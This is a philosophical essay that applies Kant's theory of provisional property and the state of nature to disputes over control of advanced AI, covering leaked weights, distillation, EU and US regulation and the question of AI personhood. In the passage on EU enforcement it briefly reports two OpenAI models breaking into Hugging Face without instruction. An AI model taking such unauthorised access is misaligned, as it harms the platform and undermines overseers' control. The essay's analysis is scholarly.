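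Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, argue that provisional ownership is logically impossible, so property cannot give anyone a duty to submit to a state. A Kantian would have to derive that duty directly from the right to freedom. Their argument is plausible if provisional ownership means both having and not having a right against everyone. It is less plausible if a provisional claim binds only some people, which is how Zhang tries to reconcile the passages.

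On Zhang's reading, Anna's claim binds only people who refuse to let a public authority decide. Bert must leave the meadow alone if he refuses to submit the dispute to public settlement, but if he is willing to, Anna must stop keeping him off. This matches the limit Kant sets at 6:267.

Zhang also answers the charge that Anna is imposing her private judgment. A refusing claimant who acts on her own view of the dispute treats that view as final for someone else. A ready claimant holds the meadow but leaves the final decision to an institution that would judge both of them, so she does not claim to be Bert's superior. She still needs a good-faith case that she was there first. Someone who arrived last week and drove out the first occupant would not gain a claim by being willing to go to court.

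This is a good explanation of the passage about fighting, because Kant is speaking there of people who intend to remain in the state of nature, and Anna does not, though she is still in it. The passages about assurance are harder to explain. Zhang suggests that readiness is itself an assurance, because a ready claimant will not use force until she has offered a public settlement and the other side has declined it. But Kant says that only a common and powerful will can assure everyone (6:256), and Anna's good intentions are neither common nor powerful. A better reply might be that Bert cannot complain about the lack of assurance if he is the one refusing to help establish such a will. Kant does not give this reply, but it fits what he says at 6:257 and 6:267.

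Zhang also argues from the German word *Anmaßung*, a pretension to authority one does not have. Kant uses it at 6:257 for the claims of someone who will not enter a civil condition. He also uses it at 6:255, just before denying that a unilateral will can bind everyone, so Zhang infers that the denial concerns only the claims of people who refuse to enter a civil condition. One word is weak evidence for this reading, especially as Kant has not yet introduced provisional possession at 6:255 and seems to be describing anyone who declares a thing to be theirs.

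There is a further worry about any reading on which provisional claims bind. If Bert already has to respect Anna's claim, why would they need a state? Zhang answers that Kant can argue for the state without mentioning provisional claims:

1. Suppose that people claim things but intend to stay in the state of nature.
2. Each of them then relies on a private view of what the rules require, so their claims bind nobody.
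3. If everybody did this, nobody could own anything external.
4. According to the postulate, people may not act on a policy that would make property impossible.
5. So they may not choose to stay.

Provisional claims enter the argument after this conclusion, as the claims of people who accept it. The argument works within its limits, but it is hard to reconcile with Kant's remark at 6:313 that provisional claims are part of the reason for leaving the state of nature. The remark helps Zhang in another way, because it implies that once people have provisional claims, there are duties of right concerning the things they claim. Kant does not say there whether these include a duty to keep off those things.

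On balance the texts favour a limited duty to respect provisional claims. The view that these claims bind nobody is hard to reconcile with 6:267, and the view that they bind everyone is hard to reconcile with the limit in that passage and with the passages on assurance. On Zhang's reading, when two ready claimants dispute the meadow, neither may use force to exclude the other, and Kant does not say who may use it until the dispute is settled. Zhang thinks this omission is harmless because both are willing to have the dispute settled. That may be true if a court can sit next week, but if it takes ten years, one claimant will have taken the hay in the meantime.

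### What an AI controller would get

Suppose a company controls the most capable AI system, and a rival in another country obtains and runs a leaked copy of its weights, the learned numbers that make the system work. No law or court has authority over both of them. As with Bert's mowing, nobody has used physical force against anyone. If control over an AI system can be acquired at all, the company's answer to the rival would differ considerably between the readings.

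If Byrd and Hruschka are right, the company has a binding claim, as long as it acquired control properly. The rival must then stop, even if it offers to put the matter before a new international body, because such a body would only secure what the company already had.

Brandt, Flikschuh and Ypi would regard the company's exclusive control as a tolerated wrong. They would say that it wrongs everyone the company excludes, but that those people have to tolerate it for now because it is a step towards a common authority. On Ypi's version, the company would need to show that there was no other way to establish that authority. That would be difficult, since states and developers can negotiate about a common authority without one of them first having exclusive control of the best system.

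For Stone and Hasan, and for Elijah, the company has no special standing against the rival. The company did nothing wrong by taking control, and the rival does not separately wrong it by running the copy, though each may be at fault for staying outside a common legal order. Ripstein and Varden would probably largely agree about the copy, but add that the company imposes its private judgment on the rival if it tries to enforce its exclusive control.

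On Zhang's reading, and roughly on Brecher's, the company could insist that the rival stop running the copy if the rival rejected any public settlement of who may run the system and on what terms. It could not demand this of a rival, government or group of users willing to have the question settled publicly. It also could not do so if it refused an offer of such a settlement itself, and a willing rival with its own good-faith claim could then use the same argument against the company.

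## Whether AI labs and states compete in a state of nature

Provisional right exists only between parties who share no civil condition. AI companies, or labs, have courts to settle their disputes, unlike Anna and Bert, who had no court that could decide about the meadow. Labs own land and chips under property law, hire staff under contract law and can sue one another. A lab that promises to hold its AI system only until a public authority exists seems to overlook the public authority that already taxes it.

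But that authority covers only some of the people the lab affects. Kant divides public right into three parts (6:311). The right of a state covers relations among people under one government, the right of nations covers relations between states, and cosmopolitan right covers the dealings of individuals and states with foreigners. In a note to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant explains that peace needs all three, because a condition of war remains if even one party can physically affect another while still in a state of nature (8:349n). A state of nature is therefore a relation between particular parties, so a lab can be in one with a foreign rival without being in one with a domestic competitor.

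### Labs under the same law

Suppose an engineer leaves one Californian lab for another and takes code with her. Both labs may believe they are in the right, but a court can hear the case and its judgment binds them both. Courts can also settle disputes over the buildings, chips and contracts through which a lab controls its system, so the lab's right to these things looks conclusive against fellow citizens.

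The state can still regulate a conclusive right. Kant allows the sovereign to tax landowners, and to abolish the estates of churches and knightly orders once public opinion no longer supports them (6:324–325). So even a lab with undisputed title to its data centres has no ground for refusing to obey a new law on what it may do with them.

It is less clear whether companies compete in a state of nature when their state has plenty of ordinary law but little law about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and the other between the United States and China. He thinks regulation plays no meaningful part in either, and that only money and physical limits, such as the supply of chips and electricity, hold the competitors back. He compares the American companies to the five mafia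 families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no regulator could control.

American labs can take their disputes over staff, code and contracts to court like any other business. Mafia families could not ask a judge to settle a dispute over the heroin trade, because the trade was a crime. If labs were literally like mafia families, they would be in something close to a state of nature with each other.

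Ferguson also describes American policy as a conscious decision not to regulate. He cites a White House framework from March 2026 that asks Congress not to create a new federal body for AI rules and to rely on existing agencies and industry standards. Only someone with the authority to regulate can decide not to. Congress might not have decided anything, and a framework from the executive is not a statute, but Congress could pass a law next year that would bind every American lab. Nobody could have passed such a law for Anna and Bert.

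Kant recognises that some complaints within a civil condition cannot be remedied by any court. In his example, a servant receives the yearly wage fixed in his contract, but the money has lost much of its value since he agreed to it. Kant thinks the complaint is fair, but a judge cannot act on it because the contract has no term about inflation (6:234–235). The lack of a legal remedy does not return the servant and his employer to a state of nature.

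American radio had a similar legal gap in 1926, when the federal government turned out to have no power to assign frequencies and stations began broadcasting over each other. The *Chicago Tribune*'s station asked a county court to stop another station from drowning out its signal. No statute covered the question, but the court decided it, mainly on the ground that the *Tribune*'s station had been using the frequency first. Congress passed a licensing law the following year. Even before then, the stations had a court to settle their dispute, although frequencies were a new kind of thing to fight over and nobody had written rules for them.

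A gap in AI regulation is therefore usually imperfect law. A lab cannot use it to claim provisional right against its fellow citizens, because they already share an institution that could settle the matter. (A lab that its own state could no longer compel would be a different case.)

### Binding rules and voluntary promises

Europe and the United States have filled the gap to very different degrees. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. The Office can also order a provider to withdraw a model, and the rules cover foreign companies that serve the European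 market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The EU's AI Act is law, but the means of enforcing it are weak. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, without anyone telling them to. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, and by March only eight member states had notified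 the Commission of their national contact points, which were due the previous August.

None of this puts European regulators and AI companies back in a state of nature. As Elijah argues about assurance in general, no real state could meet a standard of perfect enforcement. Ferguson doubts that the EU's rules can have much effect when the EU has effectively only one AI company of its own, but he was writing two months before the enforcement powers began. The rules also apply to American labs that do business in the European market.

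The United States has relied on requests and promises. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after postponing a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Under the order, the government asks some companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with four layers of controls and auditing and a vague reference to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's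 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

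The accord, which Trump compared to a constitution, is closer to what Kant calls a congress, a voluntary coalition of states that its members can dissolve at any time. Kant contrasts this with the union of the American states, which its members cannot dissolve because it rests on a constitution (6:351). A company that dismisses its auditor in February would break its word but apparently would not violate any law created by the accord.

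This limits what a controller could show by signing the accord, because it would have submitted to an auditor it chose, under standards it set, and could stop submitting to it. Ferguson mentions that every American nuclear utility joined an industry safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident, and he quotes Andy Hall's view that effective self-regulation needs regulators, insurers or courts to give its judgments weight. The accord could become that kind of self-regulation if Congress backed it with a statute. For now, the public authority that American labs share is that of Congress and the courts, and the accord adds little to it.

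### States, and labs in different states

The premise holds much more clearly between states, which Kant places in a state of nature with each other (6:344). Their rights are "merely provisional" until they form a universal association, comparable to the union that turns a people into a state (6:350).

Ferguson sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. One reason may be that such an agreement would be unusually hard to verify. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors can observe nuclear facilities because those facilities serve a narrow purpose, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. To verify limits on either, inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman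 and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems recognisable.

A cartel like this might make war less likely, and Kant would probably welcome it as an alliance that brings states closer to peace. But it would still be a partial group, and the states and companies left out would have no more reason to accept its standards than Bert had to accept Anna's stakes.

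Private labs share this problem with states when they deal with labs abroad. An American court and a Chinese court might each hear a dispute between an American and a Chinese company and reach opposite verdicts. Each verdict would be final in its own country, but no court has authority over both countries to decide which verdict counts.

### The distillation dispute

The argument over distillation is a current example. To distil a model, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers or task demonstrations. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's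 o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model.

Distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. These terms are contracts, so they bind only those who accepted them. Someone who finds the same output in a public dataset has promised OpenAI nothing. To object to that person's use of it, OpenAI would need a right against everyone. It would then be in Anna's position in July, telling strangers to keep off something that nobody is holding.

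At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

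Both governments seem to accept that stealing intellectual property is wrong, but they disagree about whether distillation, or training on another model's answers, counts as stealing. Varden's two farmers could similarly agree on who owns which bank and still disagree about the gold in the river. More information would only partly resolve the governments' disagreement. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Even if the official is right, this shows only how much of their lead American labs have lost. That loss wrongs the labs only if others had a duty not to use their models' answers.

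American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US companies now build products on Chinese open models. This makes the dispute look less one-sided, but a developer who releases a model openly has invited others to build on it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to stop competitors from training on their output. Nobody has settled whether their refusal binds people who never agreed to it.

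Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization, whose panels can hear complaints about intellectual property, so they arguably have a common judge. But it isn't clear that the organization's rules cover distillation. If the loser of such a case does not comply, the winner gets permission to retaliate with trade measures. This is better than each state acting only on its own judgment, but enforcement still depends on how much economic damage the winner can do.

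The Reuters account does not suggest that either government offered to let a third party decide. If China acts only where it finds theft, and the United States punishes what it considers theft, each is judging its own case. On Zhang's reading of provisional right, neither could then present itself as a ready claimant, so neither side's view of distillation would bind the other.

### Foreigners affected by AI

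Many people affected by an AI system live in neither country. Suppose someone uses a leaked American model to attack a hospital in Lima, and the hospital loses its records. Peruvian courts cannot order an American lab to change its security. The hospital might be able to sue in California, but the judge would apply Californian and federal law, which Peruvians had no part in making. Kant's citizens have to obey only laws they have consented to (6:314). By that standard, a foreign court that hears the case can help the hospital, but it is not a common authority.

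The EU's rules come closer, since any person may complain to the AI Office about suspected violations within its remit. But the Office applies European law, and its power over American labs fits Kant's account of cosmopolitan right, under which foreigners may offer to trade and the host may turn them away, so long as this does not destroy them (8:358). The Commission can exclude a model from the European market, but it cannot decide on behalf of Peru or the world what an American lab may build.

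Kant wrote in 1795 that the peoples of the earth had become so closely connected that a violation of right in one place was felt everywhere (8:360). This was an exaggeration then, but it is much closer to the truth for an AI system that anyone with an internet connection can use or be harmed by. A controller of advanced AI would therefore be in a state of nature, in Kant's sense, with a very large number of people who have never heard of that controller.

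### Whether any acquired right is ever conclusive

It seems that a lab's rights can be conclusive against its fellow citizens and at most provisional against everyone else. Messina (2019), in *Kant's Provisionality Thesis*, argues that in a world like ours, with people sufficiently like us, all acquired rights are necessarily provisional, including property, sovereignty and territory. On this view, a lab's rights are not conclusive even against its fellow citizens. The standard view confines provisional right to the state of nature and the transition out of it. Messina thinks that what Kant writes about relations between states and about government within them counts against the standard view.

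The international argument starts from Kant's claim that if law is missing from any of the three parts of public right, the others are undermined and must eventually collapse (6:311). Law is missing between states, whose rights are provisional until they form a universal association (6:350). Kant thinks that a state of all nations would be too large to govern, and that perpetual peace is an idea people can only approach (6:350). Citizens' property can never become fully conclusive if it depends on a condition that nobody can fully bring about.

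Taiwan shows how domestic property rights can depend on foreign relations. Factories there make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and China claims the island. A chip company may have perfect title to its factory under the law in force in Taiwan. But that law applies to the factory only because Taipei governs the island, and Taipei and Beijing have no common judge to settle their dispute over who governs it.

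A defender of the standard view can reply that the title is still conclusive between two Taiwanese companies. If they dispute ownership of the factory, a court decides, and its verdict is final between them regardless of the Chinese government's position. Kant repeatedly says that acquisition becomes conclusive in a civil condition (6:257, 6:264), and he does not add in those passages that the condition must be worldwide.

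This is a good reply about relations between citizens, but for Kant a right to a thing is a right against everyone, and a right settled only among the citizens of one state falls short of that. At 6:266 he holds that acquisition remains provisional unless the original contract extends to the whole human race. Vujeva relies on the same idea when he treats a state's own property law as provisional to some degree. So Messina seems to be right about property strictly speaking, and the standard view seems to be right about what a court can settle between two people subject to it.

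The domestic argument rests on 6:340–341, where Kant writes that only a pure republic can conclusively assign each person what is theirs. In a pure republic, the law itself rules and depends on no particular person. Other forms of state allow only provisional right within them, though they have a duty to change gradually towards a republic. If no existing state is a pure republic, nobody's property is fully conclusive, even against their neighbours.

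How far this reaches depends on how strictly one takes "pure". Kant goes on to say that in a true republic the people's representatives act for them, and a representative democracy with working courts might come close enough. A one-party state would not, so a Chinese lab's holdings would be provisional even within China. The United States comes much closer, but not in every respect. The Associated Press reports concerns about the independence of the federal centre for AI standards after its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, PBS News, 2026). If a lab's freedom to release a model came to depend on informal dealings with the people around a president, the country would be ruled less by law and more by particular persons.

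Messina says the thesis has more modest normative implications than people have appreciated, and that seems right for a lab. Even if a lab's title is provisional within its own state, its fellow citizens may not seize its data centre, and it may not ignore a court order on the ground that no state is a pure republic. The courts and the legislature are the closest thing the lab and citizens have to a united will, and overriding them by force would leave everyone further from a rightful condition. The lab owes these institutions the same obedience on the standard view. Messina's thesis mainly adds a reason to keep the present allocation open to revision, including for the sake of foreigners whom domestic law has left out. It also creates a problem for a lab that promises to hold its system only until rights become conclusive, because that might never happen.

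The two views differ even less for a state that controls advanced AI, because both treat its rights against other states as provisional. The American government may settle which American company owns a model, but not whether China must stay away from the model's capabilities. China can allow its companies to distil American models under its own law, but American labs may still have a complaint.

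## Which parts of control over AI can be acquired

Control over an AI system has several parts, so a company can't claim it as if it were a single object like a meadow. The company with the most capable system has data centres full of chips, files that contain the model's weights, staff who know how to train the next version, and contracts for electricity and more chips. It also decides what the system aims at. A rival could copy the weights without touching the chips, or hire the staff without copying the weights, so the company needs to show for each part that it has a right the rival would violate.

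Kant gives a test for this in *Private right*, the part of the *Doctrine of Right* about property and contract. Something is rightfully mine if I am so connected with it that "another's use of it without my consent would wrong me" (6:245). If it is an external object, this must be true even when I am not holding it. Kant thinks that only three kinds of external object can be mine (6:247):

- a physical thing, such as an apple or a piece of land
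- another person's performance of a particular act, which I can count as mine before it is due if they have promised it
- another person's status in relation to me, by which Kant means that they belong to my household as a spouse, child or servant

For Kant, a person can acquire a thing on their own by taking it, but can acquire another person's performance only by agreement with them. Household status requires a law that attaches rights to the relationship, and taking or agreement alone is not enough (6:276). Original acquisition is possible only for physical things (6:259), so a controller that bases its claim on having been first must identify a physical thing that it got to first.

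### Chips, contracts and know-how

Chips and data centres are physical things, and Kant's account fits them well. If a rival's engineers secretly ran a job on the company's machines overnight, they would wrong the company even if nobody was there and nothing was missing in the morning. But the company bought its chips rather than taking them as Anna took the meadow, so its title is only as good as the seller's, and other countries may contest a title that its own country recognises. If a dealer sells chips in breach of one country's export ban, that country may treat the sale as void while the buyer's country treats it as valid.

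Kant holds that a contract gives me the other person's promise, but not yet the thing they promised (6:274). If I buy a horse and leave it in the seller's stable, the horse is not mine until he delivers it, and until then I have a claim only against him (6:275). A company that has ordered a factory's entire output of chips for next year is in the same position. If the factory sells those chips to a rival, it wrongs the company, but the company has no claim against the rival, which promised it nothing. Much of a controller's expected strength may consist of such orders.

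The same is true of staff. An engineer can promise to work for the company and keep its secrets, but the company cannot acquire her services by any one-sided act, even as compensation for a wrong. Kant says that if someone wrongs me, I may demand back what was mine but gain nothing beyond that (6:271). So if a rival steals a company's files, the company does not gain a claim on the rival's engineers. Agreement has limits too, because a contract in which one person gave up all their freedom for another's benefit would be void (6:283).

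Much of the company's knowledge, such as which data to train on and how to rescue a failing training run, is in its engineers' heads. Nobody could acquire this knowledge by taking it first, in Kant's sense, because it is not a physical thing. The company can keep it secret, because outsiders have no right to be told. But innate right includes communicating one's thoughts to others (6:238), so a researcher elsewhere who discovers the same technique may use it and publish it. It is less clear whether someone who learns the technique from an engineer breaking a promise of secrecy may do the same. That person made no promise, though persuading the engineer to break hers might be a separate wrong.

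### Weights and their copies

The company most wants to claim the weights as its own, and they are the hardest case. A file on a drive is physical, since it consists of the state of a piece of hardware, so someone who carries off the drive takes a thing. Someone who breaks into the network and copies the file uses the company's machines without its consent, which wrongs the company whether or not the weights are property. But the company still has everything it had before, and the copy is now on somebody else's drive, so it is harder to say whether running the copy is a further wrong.

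Kant's arguments for property don't show that a company can acquire an exclusive right to a model's weights. His postulate assumes that a ban on ownership would put usable things out of use, but if nobody could exclude others from a set of weights, the weights would still be usable, and by more people. Two companies running the same model on separate chips also don't get in each other's way, unlike people using the same land (6:267). Copying does end the company's exclusivity and probably costs it a good deal of money, but a question of right doesn't depend on whether anyone makes a profit.

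The company might answer that it needs exclusive control because the system is dangerous in the wrong hands. That is a serious reason to guard the weights closely and to want a public law against running stolen copies, but a weaker reason to say that the company owns those copies. If a chemist publishes a recipe for nerve gas, other people may have good grounds for stopping anyone from using it, whether or not the chemist owns the recipe. The company also has only its private judgment to go on when it decides what everybody should be allowed to run.

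This also affects the dispute over the leaked copy. On Zhang's reading, a rival who refuses public settlement must leave alone anything held by a claimant who is ready to accept it. Even on that reading, the company would have to show that it holds the copy in the rival's data centre.

### Kant on copied books

Kant faced a similar problem in the book trade. German publishers' privileges usually applied only in the territory whose ruler had granted them, and printers elsewhere reprinted popular books without paying anyone. It would have been natural to argue that the author owns the text. In 1785 Kant, in *Of The Injustice of Counterfeiting Books*, declined to defend publishers in this way. Even if an author owned his thoughts, he would still have them after someone reprinted the book. Nor could the publisher rely on buyers having agreed not to copy it, since hardly anyone would buy a book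 on terms that exposed them to an investigation whenever a pirated edition appeared. (AI companies have found that people accept much longer terms if they only have to click on them.)

Kant argues instead that a book is a speech. The publisher delivers it to the public in the author's name, and the author has to answer for it. An unauthorised printer therefore conducts the author's business against the author's will, and owes the profits and compensation for any losses to the publisher whom the author chose. Kawohl's *Commentary on Kant's essay "On the Injustice of Reprinting Books" (1785)* describes this as Kant's concept of "agency without authority". Owning the copy he printed from is no defence for the printer, because it does not entitle him to make another person answerable for what he publishes.

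Kant takes the opposite view of works of art. Anyone who has rightfully acquired a drawing or a cast may copy it and sell the copies in their own name without asking the artist. His example is Lippert's *Dactyliotheca*, a collection of reproductions of engraved gems. Kant's reason is that an artwork exists as a thing by itself, whereas a book is an act of speech that belongs to the person speaking. Someone who substantially reworks a book may publish the result under their own name, and an unauthorised translation is allowed because it is no longer the same speech.

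Model weights seem closer to the gems than to the book. A person who runs them gets new text in answer to their own questions, rather than a message from the company to the public. If the rival runs the copy under its own brand, it does not speak in the company's name. It would if it sold the copy as the company's product, or if the copy still introduced itself under the company's name, since people would then blame the company for its answers. The rival could fix the second problem by renaming the copy. The comparison is imperfect because Kant allows copying only from a rightfully acquired copy. That excludes the thief, but whether it also excludes someone who later downloads the stolen file from a public website is more or less the question at issue.

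Kant's defence of publishers also gives them a duty to the public. A publisher may keep competitors out because he could not otherwise carry out that duty. If the author dies after handing over the manuscript, the publisher may not suppress it by claiming that he owns it. The public can force him to print it or hand it to someone who will, and can insist on an accurate text and enough copies to meet demand. Kant justifies exclusivity as a way to get the work to readers, so a company that keeps its best model for internal use could not rely on his argument.

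The essay also bears on training data. Kant lets the owner of a copy of a book do anything with it that they can do in their own name. This presumably includes training a model, provided the model does not reproduce the book. A lab could use this argument to defend training on other people's books, but it would then have difficulty objecting when competitors who made it no promises train on its model's answers.

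### What a developer can be first to take

Even if someone could have an exclusive right to a set of weights, the company would still have to show that the right is its own. It might point out that it spent years and billions of dollars making the weights. Kant denies that labour creates a title to land. He considers draining or ploughing a field only a sign that someone has taken possession of it, and other signs would be less trouble (6:265). A person who works land that already belongs to someone else loses the work to the owner (6:268–269). Kant suspects that people believe labour creates a title because they imagine that a thing could owe its services to whoever worked on it.

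The company can correctly reply that, unlike a farmer's field, the weights did not exist before it trained them. But under Kant's rule for such additions, what someone attaches inseparably to a thing belongs to the thing's owner, as gilding belongs to the owner of the object. If the company trained its model on rented machines, the model would belong to the machines' owner under that rule, and the company would have to rely on its rental contract. If it used its own machines, it would own the copies on those machines. In neither case would the rule give it a right to copies anywhere else.

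Kant holds that someone can acquire by first taking only as much as they can defend (6:265). A country, for example, can close its coastal waters as far as its cannon can fire, but the open sea is free because no one can hold a position on it. A copy of the weights on another continent is similarly out of range. The rule makes more sense as a limit on how much someone can take in the first place than as a condition for keeping it, because Kant insists that a claim can survive its owner's absence.

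That limit could be very generous for a controller of advanced AI. A system that is good at cyber defence and at directing drones might secure far more than a row of cannon, and the rule sets no upper bound. But the rule applies only to what nobody else already holds. Kant condemns colonists who used their superior strength to take land from the peoples of America, southern Africa and Australia, even if they meant to bring those peoples under law (6:266). Similarly, a controller could not acquire other people's data centres by force, whatever it planned to do with them.

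A lead in capability is only a comparison between what two developers can do, so the company cannot claim to have acquired its lead by being first. It can lose that lead when a rival's researchers make progress, even if no one touches anything the company has. Ripstein's *Three Defects in the State of Nature* distinguishes narrowing others' options from giving them a new duty, and a lead does only the former. Rivals may not sabotage the company, but they may catch up with it. They can also still build a capability after the company has built it, whereas Anna's taking the meadow leaves no meadow for Bert.

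A lead helps the company get scarce resources, such as building sites with a grid connection. The company can gain a right to these in the ordinary way, by buying them, but owning them does not mean it also owns its lead.

Patents give inventors exclusive rights for being first, but they presuppose a public office. A defender of the company could use Hasan's account of provisional claims to argue that, because a future authority could create exclusive rights in AI capabilities, a claim to such a right might already have some standing. This argument seems to support too many claims, since a future authority could create an exclusive right to almost anything. The case for land is stronger because, on Kant's argument, people cannot use land at all without some rule for dividing it.

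### Setting the system's aims

If an AI system is a thing, giving it aims is a way of using it. A company that sets its system to look for new antibiotics uses it much as a miller uses a mill, and needs no right beyond its right to the machines. Someone else who runs a copy on their own machines can give that copy different aims. The power to set aims is therefore not a separate object that a controller could acquire for all copies at once.

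All this assumes that the AI is not a person. Kumar, in *Kantian Agency and the AI Question*, asks whether a human being's relation to an AI is a relation between two persons, a right to a thing, or a right to a person akin to a right to a thing, which is Kant's category for the household. For Kant, a person is someone to whom actions can be imputed, and nothing can be imputed to a thing (6:223). An AI that could give laws to itself and act on them would be a person, so nobody could own it, even if they had paid to train it. Kant says that parents may not regard a child as something they made, or destroy it as if it were their property, because they have brought a free being into the world without its consent (6:280–281). They have a duty to look after the child and a right to direct its upbringing until it can support itself, and they cannot then demand repayment of what they spent. By analogy,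 the company would be at most a guardian, and would have to release the AI once it could manage on its own, even if no public authority existed yet. The company would still own the chips, but it could not use them to keep the AI captive, just as parents could not lock a grown child in a house they own.

### Holding a system and ruling people

Setting a system's aims looks less like running a mill when the aims concern what other people may do. A claim to a thing differs from a claim to direct other people, though it does require them to leave the thing alone. Kant argues in the essay on books that owning a thing can never give me a right to have another person do something for me. That right takes a separate agreement with that person. Even with a perfect title to all its chips and every copy on them, the company could not require a foreign lab to report its training runs or forbid it to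 train a competing model on the lab's own chips.

Nobody could acquire such a power by being first, either. Each person is their own master by innate right, and this freedom is not an external object that others can acquire. Kant thinks a person cannot even sell it, because people are their own masters without being their own property (6:270).

A controller might accept all this and claim authority instead of ownership. It could say that it governs temporarily, as a caretaker, and that this too is a provisional right. Pinheiro Walla points out that Kant uses "provisional" only for acquired rights, and she objects to scholars who also speak of provisional duties or of "provisionality" in general. If she is right, a controller can govern provisionally only if the right to govern can be acquired. In *Kant's Provisionality Thesis*, Messina lists sovereignty and territory among acquired rights,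 so the right to govern seems to meet this condition.

The two views are compatible, and together they give the controller less than it wants. Kant does call the rights of states provisional (6:350), but he is discussing what states hold against one another. France's right to govern Alsace, for example, is partly a right that Germany should keep out. France's authority over the people of Alsace has a different source, namely institutions that make law for them and in their name. A company has no such institutions for the people its system affects. So one can accept Messina's list and still deny that anyone who starts directing people acquires provisional sovereignty over them. A state that controls advanced AI does have authority over its own citizens, but its position towards foreigners is the same as the company's. (Whether a controller could eventually become a world government is a separate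 question.)

Much of the power that people exercise through AI looks like rule. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) argues that AI systems "already govern" when they rank speech, filter job applicants or sort benefit claims. The companies behind the most capable models also write "constitutions" and guardrails for them that affect what people worldwide can say and find out. Abiri calls this de facto public authority without the usual public authorisation. He asks whether people accept this power as rightful, not whether it is rightful. But he also argues, as Kant could have, that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, may make those decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's power to make them.

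Still, some items on Abiri's list are not rule in Kant's sense. If a company's system refuses to write an advertisement, the customer loses an option but gains no new duty, so the company no more governs the customer than a shopkeeper who won't stock cigarettes governs smokers. By contrast, a company that used its system to shut down a rival's data centre would be using force against other people, and owning the machines it used would not excuse it.

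Cases are difficult when people depend on the system. Suppose a country's hospitals, banks and ministries all run on it and would need a year to switch to another. The company then announces that it will serve only countries that adopt its rules for AI research. Formally, the company is setting terms for the use of its own machines, and on Ripstein's distinction it has only narrowed the country's options. But innate right is a right to independence from other people's choices, and the government can do little except what the company says. If one person owned all the fields around a village, the villagers could not leave without his permission, even if he never gave them an order. It seems right to treat setting terms for the use of a thing as rule over persons when people cannot realistically do without it, and otherwise as ordinary use of one's own. This test is vague, and those who control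 a system and those who depend on it will often disagree about the result.

By this test, much of what makes control of advanced AI valuable counts as rule over persons, since much of the power such systems bring is power over people. A controller may have a provisional claim to its machines and to the copies of the model on them. It must also make choices that affect every user, such as how the system answers questions about a disputed border, where even a refusal has some effect. But having to make these choices does not give it a right to others' compliance. People who get their answers elsewhere, or build a competing system with different rules, do not wrong the controller if they leave its machines alone and keep any promises they have made to it.

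## The conditions a controller must meet

A controller that properly acquired its machines and runs its own copies of a model on them does not yet have a provisional claim to them. Kant's definition of provisional possession sets two conditions (6:256–257). The possession must rest on a law of a common will, and the possessor must hold the thing in anticipation of and preparation for a civil condition. On balance, the texts favour the reading that provisional claims bind only people who refuse public settlement. On that reading, a claim must meet only these two conditions.

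### A law everyone could share

A state of nature has no legislature, so a law of a common will cannot be a statute there. The common-law condition is also unrelated to English common law. Kant rarely says what such a law contains, but he relies on two rules that seem to belong to it.

One condition is priority in time. It can rule out some claimants, though it cannot settle how much of the meadow Anna took. Anna needs only a good-faith case that she was first, not proof. A man who watched her drive in her stakes and pulled them out at night has no such case. The condition does not decide between two companies that bought the same chips from different sellers, if each sincerely believed that its seller owned them.

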